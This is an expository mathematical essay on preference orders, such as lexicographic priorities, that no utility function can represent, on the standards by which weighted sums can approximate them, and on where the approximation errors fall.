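# Approximating preferences that have no utility function, and what strong optimization does to the errors

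## Preference orders that no utility function can represent

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a real number to each possible outcome, with larger numbers for better outcomes, so a chooser can find the best available option by picking the one with the highest number. Some consistent rankings have no utility function. The standard example is an absolute priority, where no amount of one good makes up for even the smallest loss of another. Suppose a regulator ranks reservoirs by the purity of their water and considers cost only when two are equally pure. If purity varies continuously, no utility function can represent this ranking. Anyone who wants to optimize for such a ranking with a single score must approximate it, and every approximation gets some pairs of outcomes wrong. How much harm these errors do depends on where they occur and how hard the chooser searches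 for a high score.

Economic theory mostly rules out preferences that no utility function can represent, by assuming that a person will always give up some of one commodity for enough of another. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) traces this assumption back at least to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Its modern counterpart is a continuity axiom, which has one form for outcomes and another for gambles.

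### Utility representations, and why countable sets always have them

The notation a ≽ b means that a chooser weakly prefers a to b, that is, finds a at least as good as b. The relation is complete if a ≽ b or b ≽ a holds for any two outcomes, and transitive if a ≽ b and b ≽ c together imply a ≽ c. Strict preference, a ≻ b, means that a ≽ b holds but b ≽ a does not, and indifference means that both hold. *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* (Shi, Wang and Zhang, 2020) gives the usual definition of a utility representation, which is a real-valued function u on the outcomes with u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when a ≽ b. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, so any strictly increasing transformation of u represents the same order. Indifferent outcomes share a number, so we can treat each class of them as a single item. The resulting order has no ties and is called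 a chain.

Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a utility representation, even for a single good. Varma (1989) pointed this out in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, correcting the opposite claim in a finance textbook by Fama and Miller.

For a finite or countable set of outcomes, though, the claim is true. List the outcomes in any order as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and let u(a) be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n for which a ≻ xₙ. The sum is never more than 1. If a ≽ b, then by transitivity everything ranked below b is also ranked below a, so u(a) ≥ u(b). If a ≻ b and b is xₘ on the list, then 2⁻ᵐ counts towards u(a) but not u(b), so u(a) > u(b). Suppose the list is tea, coffee, water, and the chooser ranks coffee over tea over water. Then water gets 0, tea gets 1/8 (for water), and coffee gets 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. Listing the outcomes in a different order would change these numbers but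 not the ranking.

Shi and colleagues use a variant in which each outcome also receives half of its own weight. Each outcome's number then has a gap on both sides that contains no other outcome's number. An absolute priority requires these gaps, because a second criterion needs room to distinguish outcomes that tie on the first.

### The lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers

The lexicographic order takes its name from the dictionary, where the second letter affects the order of two words only if they share the first. On pairs of real numbers, (x, y) ≻ (x′, y′) if x > x′, or if x = x′ and y > y′. The order is complete and transitive, but economists have known since at least Gérard Debreu's 1954 work that no utility function represents it.

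Suppose a utility function u represented this order. For every real number x, the pair (x, 1) beats (x, 0), so u(x, 1) > u(x, 0). Let I(x) be the open interval between these two values. If z > x, then (z, 0) beats (x, 1), so u(z, 0) > u(x, 1), and all of I(z) lies above all of I(x). The intervals are therefore disjoint. Each interval contains a rational number, so we can pick one from each I(x), and different values of x receive different rational numbers. This would match the real numbers one to one with a set of rational numbers, which is impossible because the rational numbers are countable and the real numbers are not.

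The argument puts no condition on u, so it also rules out discontinuous or otherwise badly behaved functions. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) observe in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that the lexicographically ordered square and the line have the same cardinality. Every pair can therefore be given its own real number, but no such assignment preserves the order. The proof uses only two values of y, so a second criterion with a yes-or-no answer is enough to rule out a utility function when the first varies over a continuum.

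Shi and colleagues prove that a lexicographic order over several attributes, each with its own utility function, has a utility function if and only if at most one attribute has uncountably many levels and that attribute, if there is one, comes last in priority. (Levels that the chooser regards as tied count as one.) If the first coordinate, x, is rational and the second, y, is real, the countable construction gives each value of x its own gap, and a bounded increasing function fits the whole range of y into that gap. If instead x is real and y is rational, the order has no utility function, although x is a utility function on each slice where y is fixed.

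Rounding the first criterion has the same effect as making it countable. Suppose a chooser compares only the whole-number part of x and then uses y to break ties. Adding that whole number to an increasing function of y, with values strictly between 0 and 1, gives a utility function that represents the order exactly. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Yee and co-authors in which about two-thirds of subjects used lexicographic rules to evaluate smartphones. When product features come in a limited number of levels, a utility function can represent such choices, so they show that people set priorities but don't show that people have preferences no function can represent.

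### The general criterion

The proof for the lexicographic order is a special case of a test that works for every complete and transitive order. A set D of outcomes is order-dense if, whenever a ≻ b, some d in D satisfies a ≽ d ≽ b. By Debreu's theorem, a utility representation exists exactly when some countable set is order-dense. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) gives a closely related form of the theorem. The rational numbers are order-dense in the real line, and a countable set of outcomes is order-dense in itself.

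To construct a utility function from a countable order-dense set with members d₁, d₂ and so on, let u(a) be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all dₙ with a ≻ dₙ, plus the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all dₙ with a ≽ dₙ. If a ≽ b, then u(a) ≥ u(b), since every term counted for b is also counted for a. If a ≻ b, some d in the set satisfies a ≽ d ≽ b. When a ≻ d, d counts in the first sum for a but not for b. When a ∼ d, d counts in the second sum for a but not for b. In both cases u(a) > u(b).

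Conversely, suppose that u represents a chain. For each pair of rational numbers p < q, pick one outcome whose utility lies between p and q, if there is one. These outcomes form a countable set, and one of them lies between outcomes a and b whenever any third outcome does. The remaining pairs are jumps, which are neighbours with no outcome between them. Each jump leaves an empty interval between two utility values, and the intervals of different jumps are disjoint. Each interval contains a rational number, so there are only countably many jumps. Adding the lower outcome of each jump to the set therefore keeps it countable and makes it order-dense.

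The lexicographic plane fails this test. For every real x, an order-dense set must contain a point between (x, 0) and (x, 1), and every such point has first coordinate x. The set therefore contains a different point for each real x, so it is uncountable.

Giarlotta (2005) states in *The representability number of a chain* that a chain is representable if and only if it has at most countably many jumps and is separable in its order topology, which means that some countable set has a member in every non-empty open interval of the chain. The full lexicographic plane has no jumps, but it is not separable, because the vertical segments above the different values of x are uncountably many disjoint intervals and no countable set has a member in every one. When y takes only the values 0 and 1, the chain is separable but has a jump at each of the uncountably many values of x. Bosi, Daris and Sbaiz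 (2024) use this second order as one of their two basic counterexamples in *New characterizations of completely useful topologies in mathematical utility theory*.

### Four kinds of chain without a utility function

Other orders besides absolute priorities also fail the test. In *The non-existence of a utility function*, Beardon, Candeal and colleagues (2002) proved that a chain has no utility representation exactly when it is one of four kinds, which they call long, planar, Aronszajn-like and Souslin.

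- A long chain contains an uncountable well-ordered ascent, or the reverse of one. Picture a ladder with a rung above every countable collection of its rungs. Each rung and the next would need a separate interval of real numbers between them, and the rational numbers run out just as they do in the lexicographic case; a real-valued function that never reverses the order must become constant from some rung on.
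- A planar chain contains a copy of some part of the lexicographic plane that has no utility function. Absolute priorities between continuously varying goods belong here.
- An Aronszajn chain is uncountable and not long, and none of its uncountable parts has a utility function. One can represent it only in countable pieces.
- A Souslin chain has no uncountable family of disjoint open intervals, which makes it look as tame as the real line, and yet no countable set has a member in every interval. As Giarlotta notes, the usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether such chains exist.

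Giarlotta states the theorem with three classes instead of four, without a separate class for Souslin chains. The two versions are compatible because a Souslin chain is never long, so by the three-class version it must contain a planar or an Aronszajn chain. Definitions of "long" also differ. *Semicontinuous planar total preorders on non-separable metric spaces* (Campión, Candeal and Induráin, 2009) mentions only the ascent, whereas Giarlotta also includes its reverse.

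Some of the four classes are much further than others from having a utility function. One measure is how many utility functions are needed when they are listed in order of priority and each breaks the ties that the earlier ones leave. Two functions suffice for the lexicographic plane, and the lexicographic order on n real coordinates needs exactly n. For a long chain, an Aronszajn chain or a Souslin chain, Giarlotta reports or proves that no countable list is enough. A list always exists if it can be any length, a result that Blume and colleagues attribute to the economist John Chipman.

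### Continuous preferences on very large spaces

When there is a notion of distance between outcomes, a natural safeguard is to require that the preference be continuous: if a ≻ b, then every outcome close enough to a is better than b, and every outcome close enough to b is worse than a. The lexicographic order on the plane is not continuous, because (0, 1) beats (0, 0), but (ε, 0) beats (0, 1) for every ε > 0, however small.

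Every continuous, complete and transitive preference on a separable metric space has a utility function. A metric space, meaning a set with distances between its points, is separable if some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. Bundles of finitely many goods, the standard setting in elementary economics, form such a space because bundles with rational quantities come arbitrarily close to all the others. Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso (1993), in *On Non Representable Preferences*, proved that every non-separable metric space has a continuous, complete and transitive preference that no utility function represents. *On the existence of continuous preference orderings without utility representations* (Estevez Toranzo and Hervés-Beloso, 1995) is the journal publication of this work.

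Their construction ranks outcomes by height on an uncountable ladder, with higher outcomes preferred. Ordinary intervals fill the gaps between neighbouring rungs so that height can vary continuously. A non-separable metric space contains uncountably many points that all keep some fixed minimum distance from one another, so one can surround them with balls of equal radius that do not touch. Each rung is assigned to the centre of a different ball. Every outcome outside the balls has height zero. Inside a ball, height rises continuously from zero at the edge to the assigned rung at the centre, which is possible because the part of the filled-in ladder below any given rung is a copy of an ordinary interval. The resulting preference is continuous, but for every countable set of outcomes, some outcome is better than all of them. A preference with a utility function cannot have that property, because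 some countable set of outcomes always bounds it above and below.

Non-separable spaces are common when outcomes contain infinitely many details. Campión and colleagues mention the space of bounded measurable functions, which economists use for allocations over time or over states of nature. A simpler example is the space of bounded infinite sequences, with one number per period, where the distance between two sequences is their largest difference in any period. There are uncountably many sequences of zeros and ones, and any two different ones are at distance 1, so the space is not separable. When outcomes are infinite histories like these, continuity no longer guarantees a utility function.

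Some reasonable preferences over such histories do have a utility function. One example is a continuous preference over bounded sequences that favours any history that is better in every period and never ranks a history below one that is no better in any period. Each history is then exactly as good as some constant history, and the constant histories with rational levels form a countable order-dense set. The preferences that the theorem supplies are more contrived. They are also long, and they could not be lexicographic, because Campión and colleagues show that no continuous preference can be planar on a metric space in which a continuous path joins any two points. On such a space, continuity rules out an absolute priority between continuously varying goods, but it still allows an endless ascent if the space is non-separable.

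### Priorities over lotteries

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Just three outcomes give uncountably many lotteries, so preferences over lotteries may have no utility function even when the ranking of the outcomes is trivial to represent.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a preference over lotteries follows expected utility exactly when it satisfies four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom, requires that if p ≽ q ≽ r, then some probability α makes the chooser indifferent between q and a gamble that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. Despite the shared name, this condition concerns probabilities, not distances between outcomes.

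Suppose the possible outcomes are catastrophe, getting nothing and getting one dollar. The rule "first minimize the chance of catastrophe, then maximize the chance of the dollar" violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. It ranks getting nothing between the dollar and catastrophe, so continuity requires some gamble between those two to be exactly as good as getting nothing. But any gamble with a chance of catastrophe, however small, is worse than getting nothing, and a gamble with no such chance is just the dollar, which is better. Independence holds because mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportion shrinks the differences in their chances of catastrophe and of the dollar by the same factor, which leaves their lexicographic ranking unchanged.

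Expected utility therefore cannot represent these preferences, since for any finite penalty on catastrophe, the dollar outweighs a small enough chance of it. A more elaborate function of the probabilities cannot represent them either. For each chance of catastrophe below 1, the lottery that puts all the remaining probability on the dollar is preferred to the one that puts it all on nothing. The utilities of each such pair would have to span an interval, and the intervals for different chances would have to be disjoint, which is impossible for the same reason as in the plane.

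Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences that violate continuity can still be represented by vectors of utilities. In the version of his theorem that Blume and colleagues state for finitely many outcomes, a preference over lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if one can give each outcome a vector of utilities, take expectations component by component, and compare the results lexicographically. With n outcomes, n − 1 components are enough. For the rule above, give catastrophe the vector (−1, 0), nothing (0, 0) and the dollar (0, 1). A gamble with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 99 per cent chance of the dollar then has expected utility (−0.01, 0.99). It ranks below getting nothing for certain, which has (0, 0), and above a gamble with the same 1 per cent risk and no dollar, which has (−0.01, 0).

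Blume and colleagues sketch a proof that shows where the priorities come from. It represents each lottery as a point in n − 1 dimensions and considers all the directions that lead from a worse lottery to a better one. By independence, these directions form a convex cone that does not contain zero, so the whole cone lies on or to one side of some plane through zero. The distance from that plane is the first utility. It settles every comparison except those whose direction lies in the plane, and for these one repeats the step in one dimension fewer. If continuity holds, the first utility settles every comparison.

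Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with finitely many components but no explicit limit on the number of outcomes. Blume and colleagues are more careful, noting that infinitely many outcomes may require infinitely many components unless one adds a further axiom. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) recounts that the infinite case rests on work by Hausner and James Wendel, who proved a version of an older theorem of Hans Hahn about ordered spaces.

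Whether rationality requires continuity is debatable. Blume and colleagues report a view, which they attribute to Marcel Richter, that theorists have assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes behaviour. They also cite Chipman's model of an investor who first minimizes the probability of ruin and then maximizes expected wealth. This policy is easy to understand, but no scalar utility represents it exactly. However, people cross busy roads on trivial errands, which nobody who gave survival absolute priority would do if staying at home were safer.

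### Incomplete and cyclic preferences

All the orders above are complete and transitive, and they lack a utility function only because they don't fit into the real line. Incomplete preferences fail for a simpler reason, which is that any two real numbers are comparable. A chooser who can neither rank two careers nor call them equally good therefore has no utility function, even if those careers are the only outcomes. The usual remedy is a family of functions, with a ≽ b exactly when u(a) ≥ u(b) for every function u in the family. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) reviews results of this type, including an extension to lotteries by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. Such a family leaves two outcomes unranked when its functions disagree, whereas Hausner's vectors are compared one component at a time in order of priority, so any two outcomes can be compared. A cycle, in which a beats b, b beats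 c and c beats a, has no utility function because u(a) would have to be greater than itself, and no family of functions or priority list of real numbers can represent it either.

A maximizer is a person or machine that chooses an available option with the highest value under its utility function. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop reflecting the goal it stood for once someone optimizes strongly for the measure.

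## What it means to approximate such an order, and which approximations exist

The claim that utility functions can approximate a lexicographic order "to any desired precision" has no meaning until one specifies how to measure closeness, because a ranking has no units of error. The usual way to compare two functions, by the largest difference between their values, doesn't work here. An order without a utility function has no values to compare against, and even when a utility function exists, multiplying it by a thousand changes the differences but not the ranking.

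This section uses four standards for a good approximation: agreement on finite sets of outcomes, a sequence of functions that ranks each pair correctly from some point on, a small probability of misranking a random pair, and convergence of the whole preference relation. The main example is the weighted sum u = x + εy, where x is the first criterion, y is the second and ε is a small positive weight. As ε shrinks, the weighted sum does well on the first three standards, but its preference relation converges to one that ignores y.

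### Agreement on finite sets

The construction for countable sets in the previous section already meets this standard, because it gives every complete and transitive order a utility function on any finite list of outcomes.

For the lexicographic order, a weighted sum also works if ε is smaller than the smallest non-zero gap in x divided by the largest gap in y. Suppose the regulator from the previous section compares three reservoirs by purity in per cent and then by savings in millions of dollars. Reservoir A has (99.90, 2), B has (99.90, 5) and C has (99.88, 40), so the true ranking is B, A, C. With ε = 0.0005, the weighted sum ranks them correctly, with scores of 99.9025 for B, 99.901 for A and 99.900 for C. A fourth reservoir, D, with (99.8999, 10), should come third, but its score is 99.9049, the highest of all. Any ε below 0.0000125 corrects the ranking of these four, but adding another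 reservoir that is almost as pure as A and saves much more can make it wrong again.

Finite data on choices can never show that a chooser with complete and transitive preferences lacks a utility function, because some utility function always fits a finite list of such choices. In *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) formalize this by defining the empirical content of a theory as what remains after weakening it just enough that finite data could refute every claim it makes. The theory that people maximize utility has some empirical content, because observing someone strictly prefer a to b, b to c and c to a would refute it. But the existence of a utility function adds nothing testable to the hypothesis that people maximize a complete and transitive preference. Their example is the lexicographic order, which has no utility function even though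 every finite set of comparisons taken from it is consistent with having one.

The reason is that transitivity forbids a certain pattern among three outcomes, so a single instance refutes it, whereas a utility function exists only if some countable set of outcomes is order-dense. To refute that second claim, as Chambers and Echenique (2016) note in *Revealed Preference and Model Theory*, one would have to show that every countable set of outcomes fails to be order-dense, which nobody could finish. Even an endless series of choices would not be enough, because it would involve only countably many outcomes.

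Agreement on a finite set of outcomes is a weak standard because the utility function may change completely whenever the set grows. The standard also puts no limit on how badly the function ranks outcomes outside the set.

### Ranking each pair correctly from some point on

A more demanding standard uses one sequence of functions u₁, u₂, u₃, …, fixed in advance. The sequence is eventually correct if, for every pair with a ≻ b, there is some N such that uₙ(a) > uₙ(b) for all n ≥ N, and any two indifferent outcomes have equal values from some point on. N may depend on the pair.

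The sequence uₙ = x + y/n is eventually correct for the lexicographic order on the plane. Let a = (x, y) be strictly better than b = (x′, y′). The difference between their scores is

uₙ(a) − uₙ(b) = (x − x′) + (y − y′)/n.

The difference is positive for every n if x = x′, since then y > y′, and also if x > x′ and y ≥ y′. In the remaining case, x > x′ and y < y′, the two criteria conflict. The difference is then positive, and the ranking of the pair correct, exactly when n > (y′ − y)/(x − x′).

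For a pair on which the criteria conflict, the waiting time is therefore |y − y′|/|x − x′|. It is 38/0.02 = 1,900 for reservoirs A and C, and 8/0.0001 = 80,000 for A and D. Waiting times have no upper bound, even if y lies in [0, 1], because the pair (δ, 0) and (0, 1) has a waiting time of 1/δ and δ can be as small as we like.

Shrinking the weight faster, say with 2⁻ⁿ in place of 1/n, shortens the wait for any given pair, but the waiting times still have no upper bound. This is true of every eventually correct sequence for this order, because if all pairs were correct from some N on, u_N would be a utility function, and the lexicographic order has none. Replacing y with σ(y), where σ is increasing and takes values between 0 and 1, gives x + σ(y)/n, whose waiting time is at most 1/|x − x′|, however far apart y and y′ are.

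The method extends to longer lists of priorities. With three criteria, one can use x + y/n + z/n². With an infinite ordered list of criteria that all take values in the same bounded range, one can divide the criteria by successive powers of n and add the results. For any two outcomes, the first criterion on which they differ outweighs all the later ones combined when n is large enough.

An eventually correct sequence also agrees with the order on every finite set from some point on, because the set has only finitely many pairs and there is a last one to become permanently correct. Every order has, for each finite set, a function that agrees with it on that set. This does not guarantee an eventually correct sequence, because for a very large order there may be no countable collection of functions in which every pair is ranked correctly by at least one.

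An order with more than continuum-many indifference classes (more than there are real numbers) has no eventually correct sequence. Suppose that a sequence u₁, u₂, … is eventually correct for some order. We pick one outcome a from each indifference class and label it with the sequence of its values, u₁(a), u₂(a) and so on. If a ≻ b, then uₙ(a) and uₙ(b) differ for all large n, so different classes receive different labels. We can encode each label as an infinite string of zeros and ones by mapping its terms one-to-one into the interval from 0 to 1, writing each in binary, and interleaving their digits. Different labels give different strings, and there are only continuum-many strings, so the order has at most continuum-many indifference classes.

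One such order ranks outcomes by yes-or-no criteria, one for every real number. The axiom of choice guarantees that the criteria can be arranged by priority so that any non-empty collection of them has a highest-priority member. The highest-priority criterion on which any two distinct outcomes differ then settles their ranking, so the order is complete and transitive. The outcomes correspond to the sets of real numbers, so there are more than continuum-many of them.

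An order must be within the size limit to have an eventually correct sequence, but that may not be sufficient. Many orders within the limit have such a sequence, including some long orders. The usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether every order within the limit has one.

### A small chance of misranking a random pair

The unbounded waiting times may not matter if pairs with long waits are rare. One can therefore judge an approximating function by the probability that it misranks two randomly drawn outcomes, meaning that it ties or reverses them although the true order strictly ranks them. The results depend heavily on the probability distribution used to draw the outcomes.

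For any fixed distribution on the plane, the error of x + y/n goes to zero as n grows. The function misranks a pair only if the pair's waiting time is at least n. As n increases, the set of such pairs shrinks, and no pair stays in it forever, so its probability tends to zero. Someone who knows the distribution can therefore make the error as small as they like by choosing a small enough weight on y. How small the weight must be depends on how often the distribution produces near-ties in x, which the next section calculates for simple cases.

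No positive weight is safe for every distribution. Fix n and consider the outcomes (s/(2n), 1 − s), with s drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Outcomes with a higher s have more of the first criterion and are truly better, but their scores are

s/(2n) + (1 − s)/n = 1/n − s/(2n),

which falls as s rises. The function reverses every pair of different outcomes, so the error probability is 1. The outcomes lie on a line along which each small gain in x costs a large amount of y. This can happen in practice if the designer of a water system has already discarded all the options that are worse in both purity and cost, because the options left are those on which the two criteria conflict.

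A utility function can also have a low error probability while ignoring the second criterion. If x has a continuous distribution, two independent draws tie on x with probability zero. The function u = x, which ignores y, then has an error probability of exactly zero, whereas a weighted sum usually has a positive one. If instead x is 0 or 1 with equal probability and y is uniform between 0 and 1, then u = x ties half of all pairs and gets them wrong, while x + εy gets every pair right for any positive ε below 1. Representing the second criterion reduces the error probability only to the extent that the distribution produces exact ties on the first.

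### Convergence of the whole relation

To define closeness between preferences, economists usually treat each preference as the set R of all pairs (a, b) with a ≽ b. This requires neither a list of outcomes nor a probability distribution. If outcomes are points in the plane, each pair is a point in four-dimensional space and R is a region of that space. A complete and transitive order is continuous exactly when R is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

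A sequence of such sets Rₙ converges to a closed set R if two conditions hold:

- Every pair in R is the limit of some sequence of pairs (aₙ, bₙ) with each (aₙ, bₙ) in Rₙ.
- Whenever pairs taken from infinitely many of the Rₙ converge, their limit is in R.

This is called closed convergence. When the outcomes form a closed and bounded region, it means that the Hausdorff distance between Rₙ and R goes to zero. This distance is the smallest number r such that every point of either set is within r of some point of the other set.

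Chambers, Echenique and Lambert defend this standard in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), arguing that people with similar preferences should behave similarly when they face similar decisions. If someone strictly prefers a to b, then anyone with a close enough preference should strictly prefer a′ to b′ whenever a′ is close enough to a and b′ to b. Under their assumptions, closed convergence is the weakest notion of convergence with this property. In *Recovering Utility* (2023), they cite a theorem of Andreu Mas-Colell that connects closed convergence with utility functions. For a broad class of outcome spaces, including the plane, one can assign a utility function to every continuous preference so that the utilities vary continuously with both the preference and the outcome.

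Now let Rₙ be the relation given by the weighted sum x + εₙy, where the weights εₙ shrink to zero. These relations converge to R₀, the relation that depends only on x and contains (a, b) whenever x ≥ x′.

To check the second condition, suppose that aₙ = (xₙ, yₙ) and bₙ = (x′ₙ, y′ₙ) converge to a = (x, y) and b = (x′, y′), and that xₙ + εₙyₙ ≥ x′ₙ + εₙy′ₙ for infinitely many n. The terms with εₙ vanish in the limit because yₙ and y′ₙ converge, so x ≥ x′. To check the first, suppose that x ≥ x′. If the weighted sum ranks a below b, then y′ > y, and raising the first coordinate of a by εₙ(y′ − y) makes its score at least that of b. This adjustment shrinks to zero as n grows.

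For example, (0, 1) beats (0, 0) in the lexicographic order and under every weighted sum. But the weighted sum x + y/n gives (1/n, 0) and (0, 1) the same score, so Rₙ ranks (1/n, 0) at least as high as (0, 1). As n grows, (1/n, 0) approaches (0, 0), so the limit must rank (0, 0) at least as high as (0, 1). Since it also ranks (0, 1) at least as high as (0, 0), the limit treats the two outcomes as equally good, ignoring the second criterion even though every Rₙ takes it into account.

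Limits under closed convergence are closed sets by definition, and the lexicographic relation is not closed, so no sequence of relations can converge to it. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, recall that the continuous relations on a large class of spaces form a compact set. On those spaces, any sequence of continuous preferences meant to approximate a lexicographic order therefore has a subsequence that converges to a continuous preference instead.

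When outcomes lie in the unit square, the Hausdorff distance from Rₙ to the lexicographic relation is at most εₙ, so Rₙ converges to that relation if we drop the requirement that the limit be closed. But the lexicographic relation and "only x matters" are at distance zero from each other, because adding all the missing limit points to the first gives the second. By this measure, a regulator who ignores cost approximates the lexicographic regulator perfectly.

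### Recovering preferences from finite data

The same problem affects attempts to learn a preference by observing choices. In the basic model of Chambers and colleagues, an experimenter offers a subject a series of pairs of alternatives and records which alternative the subject picks from each. The pairs come from a set that contains alternatives arbitrarily close to every possible one, and the experimenter eventually offers every pair in that set. At each stage, the experimenter takes as an estimate any preference from a given class that is consistent with the choices so far. The question is whether these estimates converge to the subject's true preference.

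They do if the true preference belongs to the class and the class satisfies two conditions. First, every preference in it must be locally strict, meaning that whenever a ≽ b, there are alternatives arbitrarily close to a and b for which the preference is strict. This rules out whole regions of indifference. Second, the class must be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its preferences. The space of alternatives must also satisfy some regularity conditions, which hold for ordinary bundles of goods.

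Their definition of a preference requires continuity. Without it, they write, "no meaningful inferences can be made with any finite amount of data". A finite experiment leaves almost all alternatives untested, and the experimenter can learn about these only by assuming that the subject ranks them much like similar alternatives that were tested. A lexicographic chooser violates this assumption wherever two options tie on x, because the slightest change in x can reverse the choice.

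Even with continuity, the estimates can go badly wrong if the class of preferences is too broad. The *Supplement to "Recovering Preferences from Finite Data"* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) gives an example in which the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1. On the finitely many alternatives tested so far, the subject's preference has a utility function with values between −1/2 and 1/2. Between each pair of neighbouring tested points, the construction adds a spike up to 1 and another down to −1, then joins all the points with straight lines. This function agrees with every observed choice. But as the tested points fill the interval, the spikes crowd together, and near any two alternatives there are others ranked in either order. The estimates therefore converge to indifference among all alternatives, whatever the subject's true preference, even though a complete record of the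 infinite experiment would identify that preference exactly.

Requiring preferences to strictly favour any bundle with more of every good rules out such spikes. Chambers and colleagues show that, for bundles with positive amounts of each good, their conditions hold for the class of continuous preferences that meet this requirement and satisfy a weak form of transitivity.

When the subject is lexicographic, the theorem implies that all estimates from this class converge to the preference "only x matters". This preference belongs to the class because it is continuous and a bundle with more of everything has more x. It is also consistent with all the subject's choices. The subject always takes the bundle with more x, and takes the one with more y when two bundles tie on x. In the model, a choice counts only as evidence that the chosen bundle is at least as good as the other, and "only x matters"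 ranks tied bundles as equally good.

The experimenter would get no warning that the estimates were converging to a preference the subject does not have. At every stage, some weighted sum fits all the choices exactly, including those between bundles that tie on x, and the estimates approach a single well-behaved preference as the data grow.

For continuous preferences, by contrast, the theory gives "any desired precision" a definite meaning and an estimate of its cost. In a second model, the experimenter draws the pairs at random and the subject sometimes makes mistakes, but is always more likely to choose the preferred option when there is one. The estimate is the preference that contradicts the fewest observed choices. For bundles of d goods, Chambers and colleagues bound the number of choices needed to come within distance η of the true preference with probability 1 − δ. Under some further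 conditions, including a limit on the variety of choice patterns that the class can fit, the bound is proportional to

(1/η)⁴ᵈ⁺²ᵏ · ln(1/δ),

where k describes how quickly choices become random as two bundles become more alike. With two goods and k = 1, halving η multiplies the bound by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. They measure distance with a slight variant of the Hausdorff distance.

### The view that only idealized limits are affected

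In online discussions of coherence theorems, people often argue that the lack of a utility function is a problem only in idealized limits. (Coherence theorems aim to show that a chooser who does not maximize expected utility will, in some situations, do worse by their own standards.) On this view, one can treat a lexicographic order as the limit of ordinary utility functions, much as physicists treat an infinitely narrow spike as the limit of ordinary curves. One calculates with a small positive weight on the second criterion and lets the weight go to zero at the end. People who hold this view often add that exact ties on the first criterion almost never happen in practice, so the second criterion hardly matters.

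A chooser who will only ever face a known, finite list of outcomes can use a utility function that ranks all of them correctly. No one could tell from a finite record of choices that the underlying order has no utility function.

The lexicographic order on the plane ranks outcomes by x and uses y only to break ties. The utility functions x + y/n approximate it in the sense of eventual correctness, since they rank any two fixed outcomes correctly once n is large enough. Many other orders can be approximated in the same sense, but an order with more than continuum-many indifference classes cannot. Even in the plane, no single n works for all pairs. A maximizer that searches an infinite menu at a fixed n may therefore choose an option that is worse than another on the menu, because the weight 1/n on y is still too large to rank that pair correctly.

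A utility function can approximate the lexicographic order, in the sense of having a small chance of misranking a random pair, under any distribution fixed in advance. It does this by giving the lower-priority attribute a small enough weight, but a weight that is small enough for one distribution can reverse every pair under another.

Under closed convergence the view fails, because the limit of the weighted sums is a different preference. The two arguments for the view also conflict. The first depends on keeping the second criterion at every stage so that tied outcomes are ranked correctly in the limit, but according to the second argument, that criterion can be dropped. A regulator persuaded by the first argument would choose the cheaper of two equally pure reservoirs, while one persuaded by the second might choose either.

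A better argument for the view is that real instruments have limited resolution. If a laboratory reports purity only to the nearest hundredth of a per cent, the order on reported outcomes has an exact utility function, like the rounded order in the previous section. Ties in purity are then common, and the second criterion, cost, decides between them. But the regulator now treats reservoirs that differ by less than the resolution as equally pure, and will accept slightly dirtier water to save money. That is a reasonable policy, and perhaps the only practical one, but it no longer gives purity absolute priority.

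## Where the errors lie in the lexicographic case

Any real-valued function, continuous or not, that approximates the lexicographic order on pairs (x, y) makes one of two kinds of error. Either it ignores the second criterion at almost every value of x, or it reverses the order of some outcomes, scoring one with less of the first criterion above one with more.

### Ignore or reverse

A column is the set of all outcomes that share a given value of x. Let v be a function that never reverses a strict preference, so that v(a) ≥ v(b) whenever a ≻ b. Then v is constant on all but countably many columns.

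To prove this, let I(x) be the open interval between the lower and upper limits of the values that v takes on column x. If z > x, every outcome in column z is better than every outcome in column x, so no value of v on column x exceeds any value on column z. The intervals I(x) and I(z) therefore do not overlap. If v is not constant on a column, that column's interval is non-empty. There are only countably many non-empty intervals, because each contains a different rational number.

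The proof that the lexicographic order has no utility function uses the same kind of intervals. A function that allows ties can avoid reversing any preferences, but only if nearly all the intervals are empty.

The proof by Shi and colleagues that such orders lack a utility function gives another view of the same obstacle. Follow v along two levels of the second criterion, say y = 0 and y = 1. For any z > x,

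v(x, 0) ≤ v(x, 1) ≤ v(z, 0).

If v never reverses a pair, then v(x, 1) lies between v(x, 0) and v(z, 0) for every z > x. Unless v jumps at x, v(z, 0) falls to v(x, 0) as z falls towards x, so v(x, 1) must equal v(x, 0). Therefore v can reflect the second criterion only where it jumps as x increases, and an increasing function can jump at only countably many places. If v takes values between 0 and 1, the intervals it covers on different columns have a combined length of at most 1, so v can vary by 0.01 or more on at most 100 columns.

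Every interval of x can still contain some of the countable exceptions. Let x and y range from 0 to 1, list the rational numbers in that range as q₁, q₂, q₃, ..., and give qₖ the weight 2⁻ᵏ. Let v(x, y) be the total weight of the rational numbers below x, plus 2⁻ᵏy if x = qₖ. This function never reverses a pair, and it correctly ranks outcomes that share a rational x by their y values. Zheng uses the same idea in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences* to build a utility function for rational x. (The printed formula adds the weights of the rational numbers earlier in the list, but it should add the weights of the smaller ones.) At every irrational x, however, v ignores y. If x has a continuous distribution, it is irrational with probability 1, so the exceptions make no difference to a random outcome.

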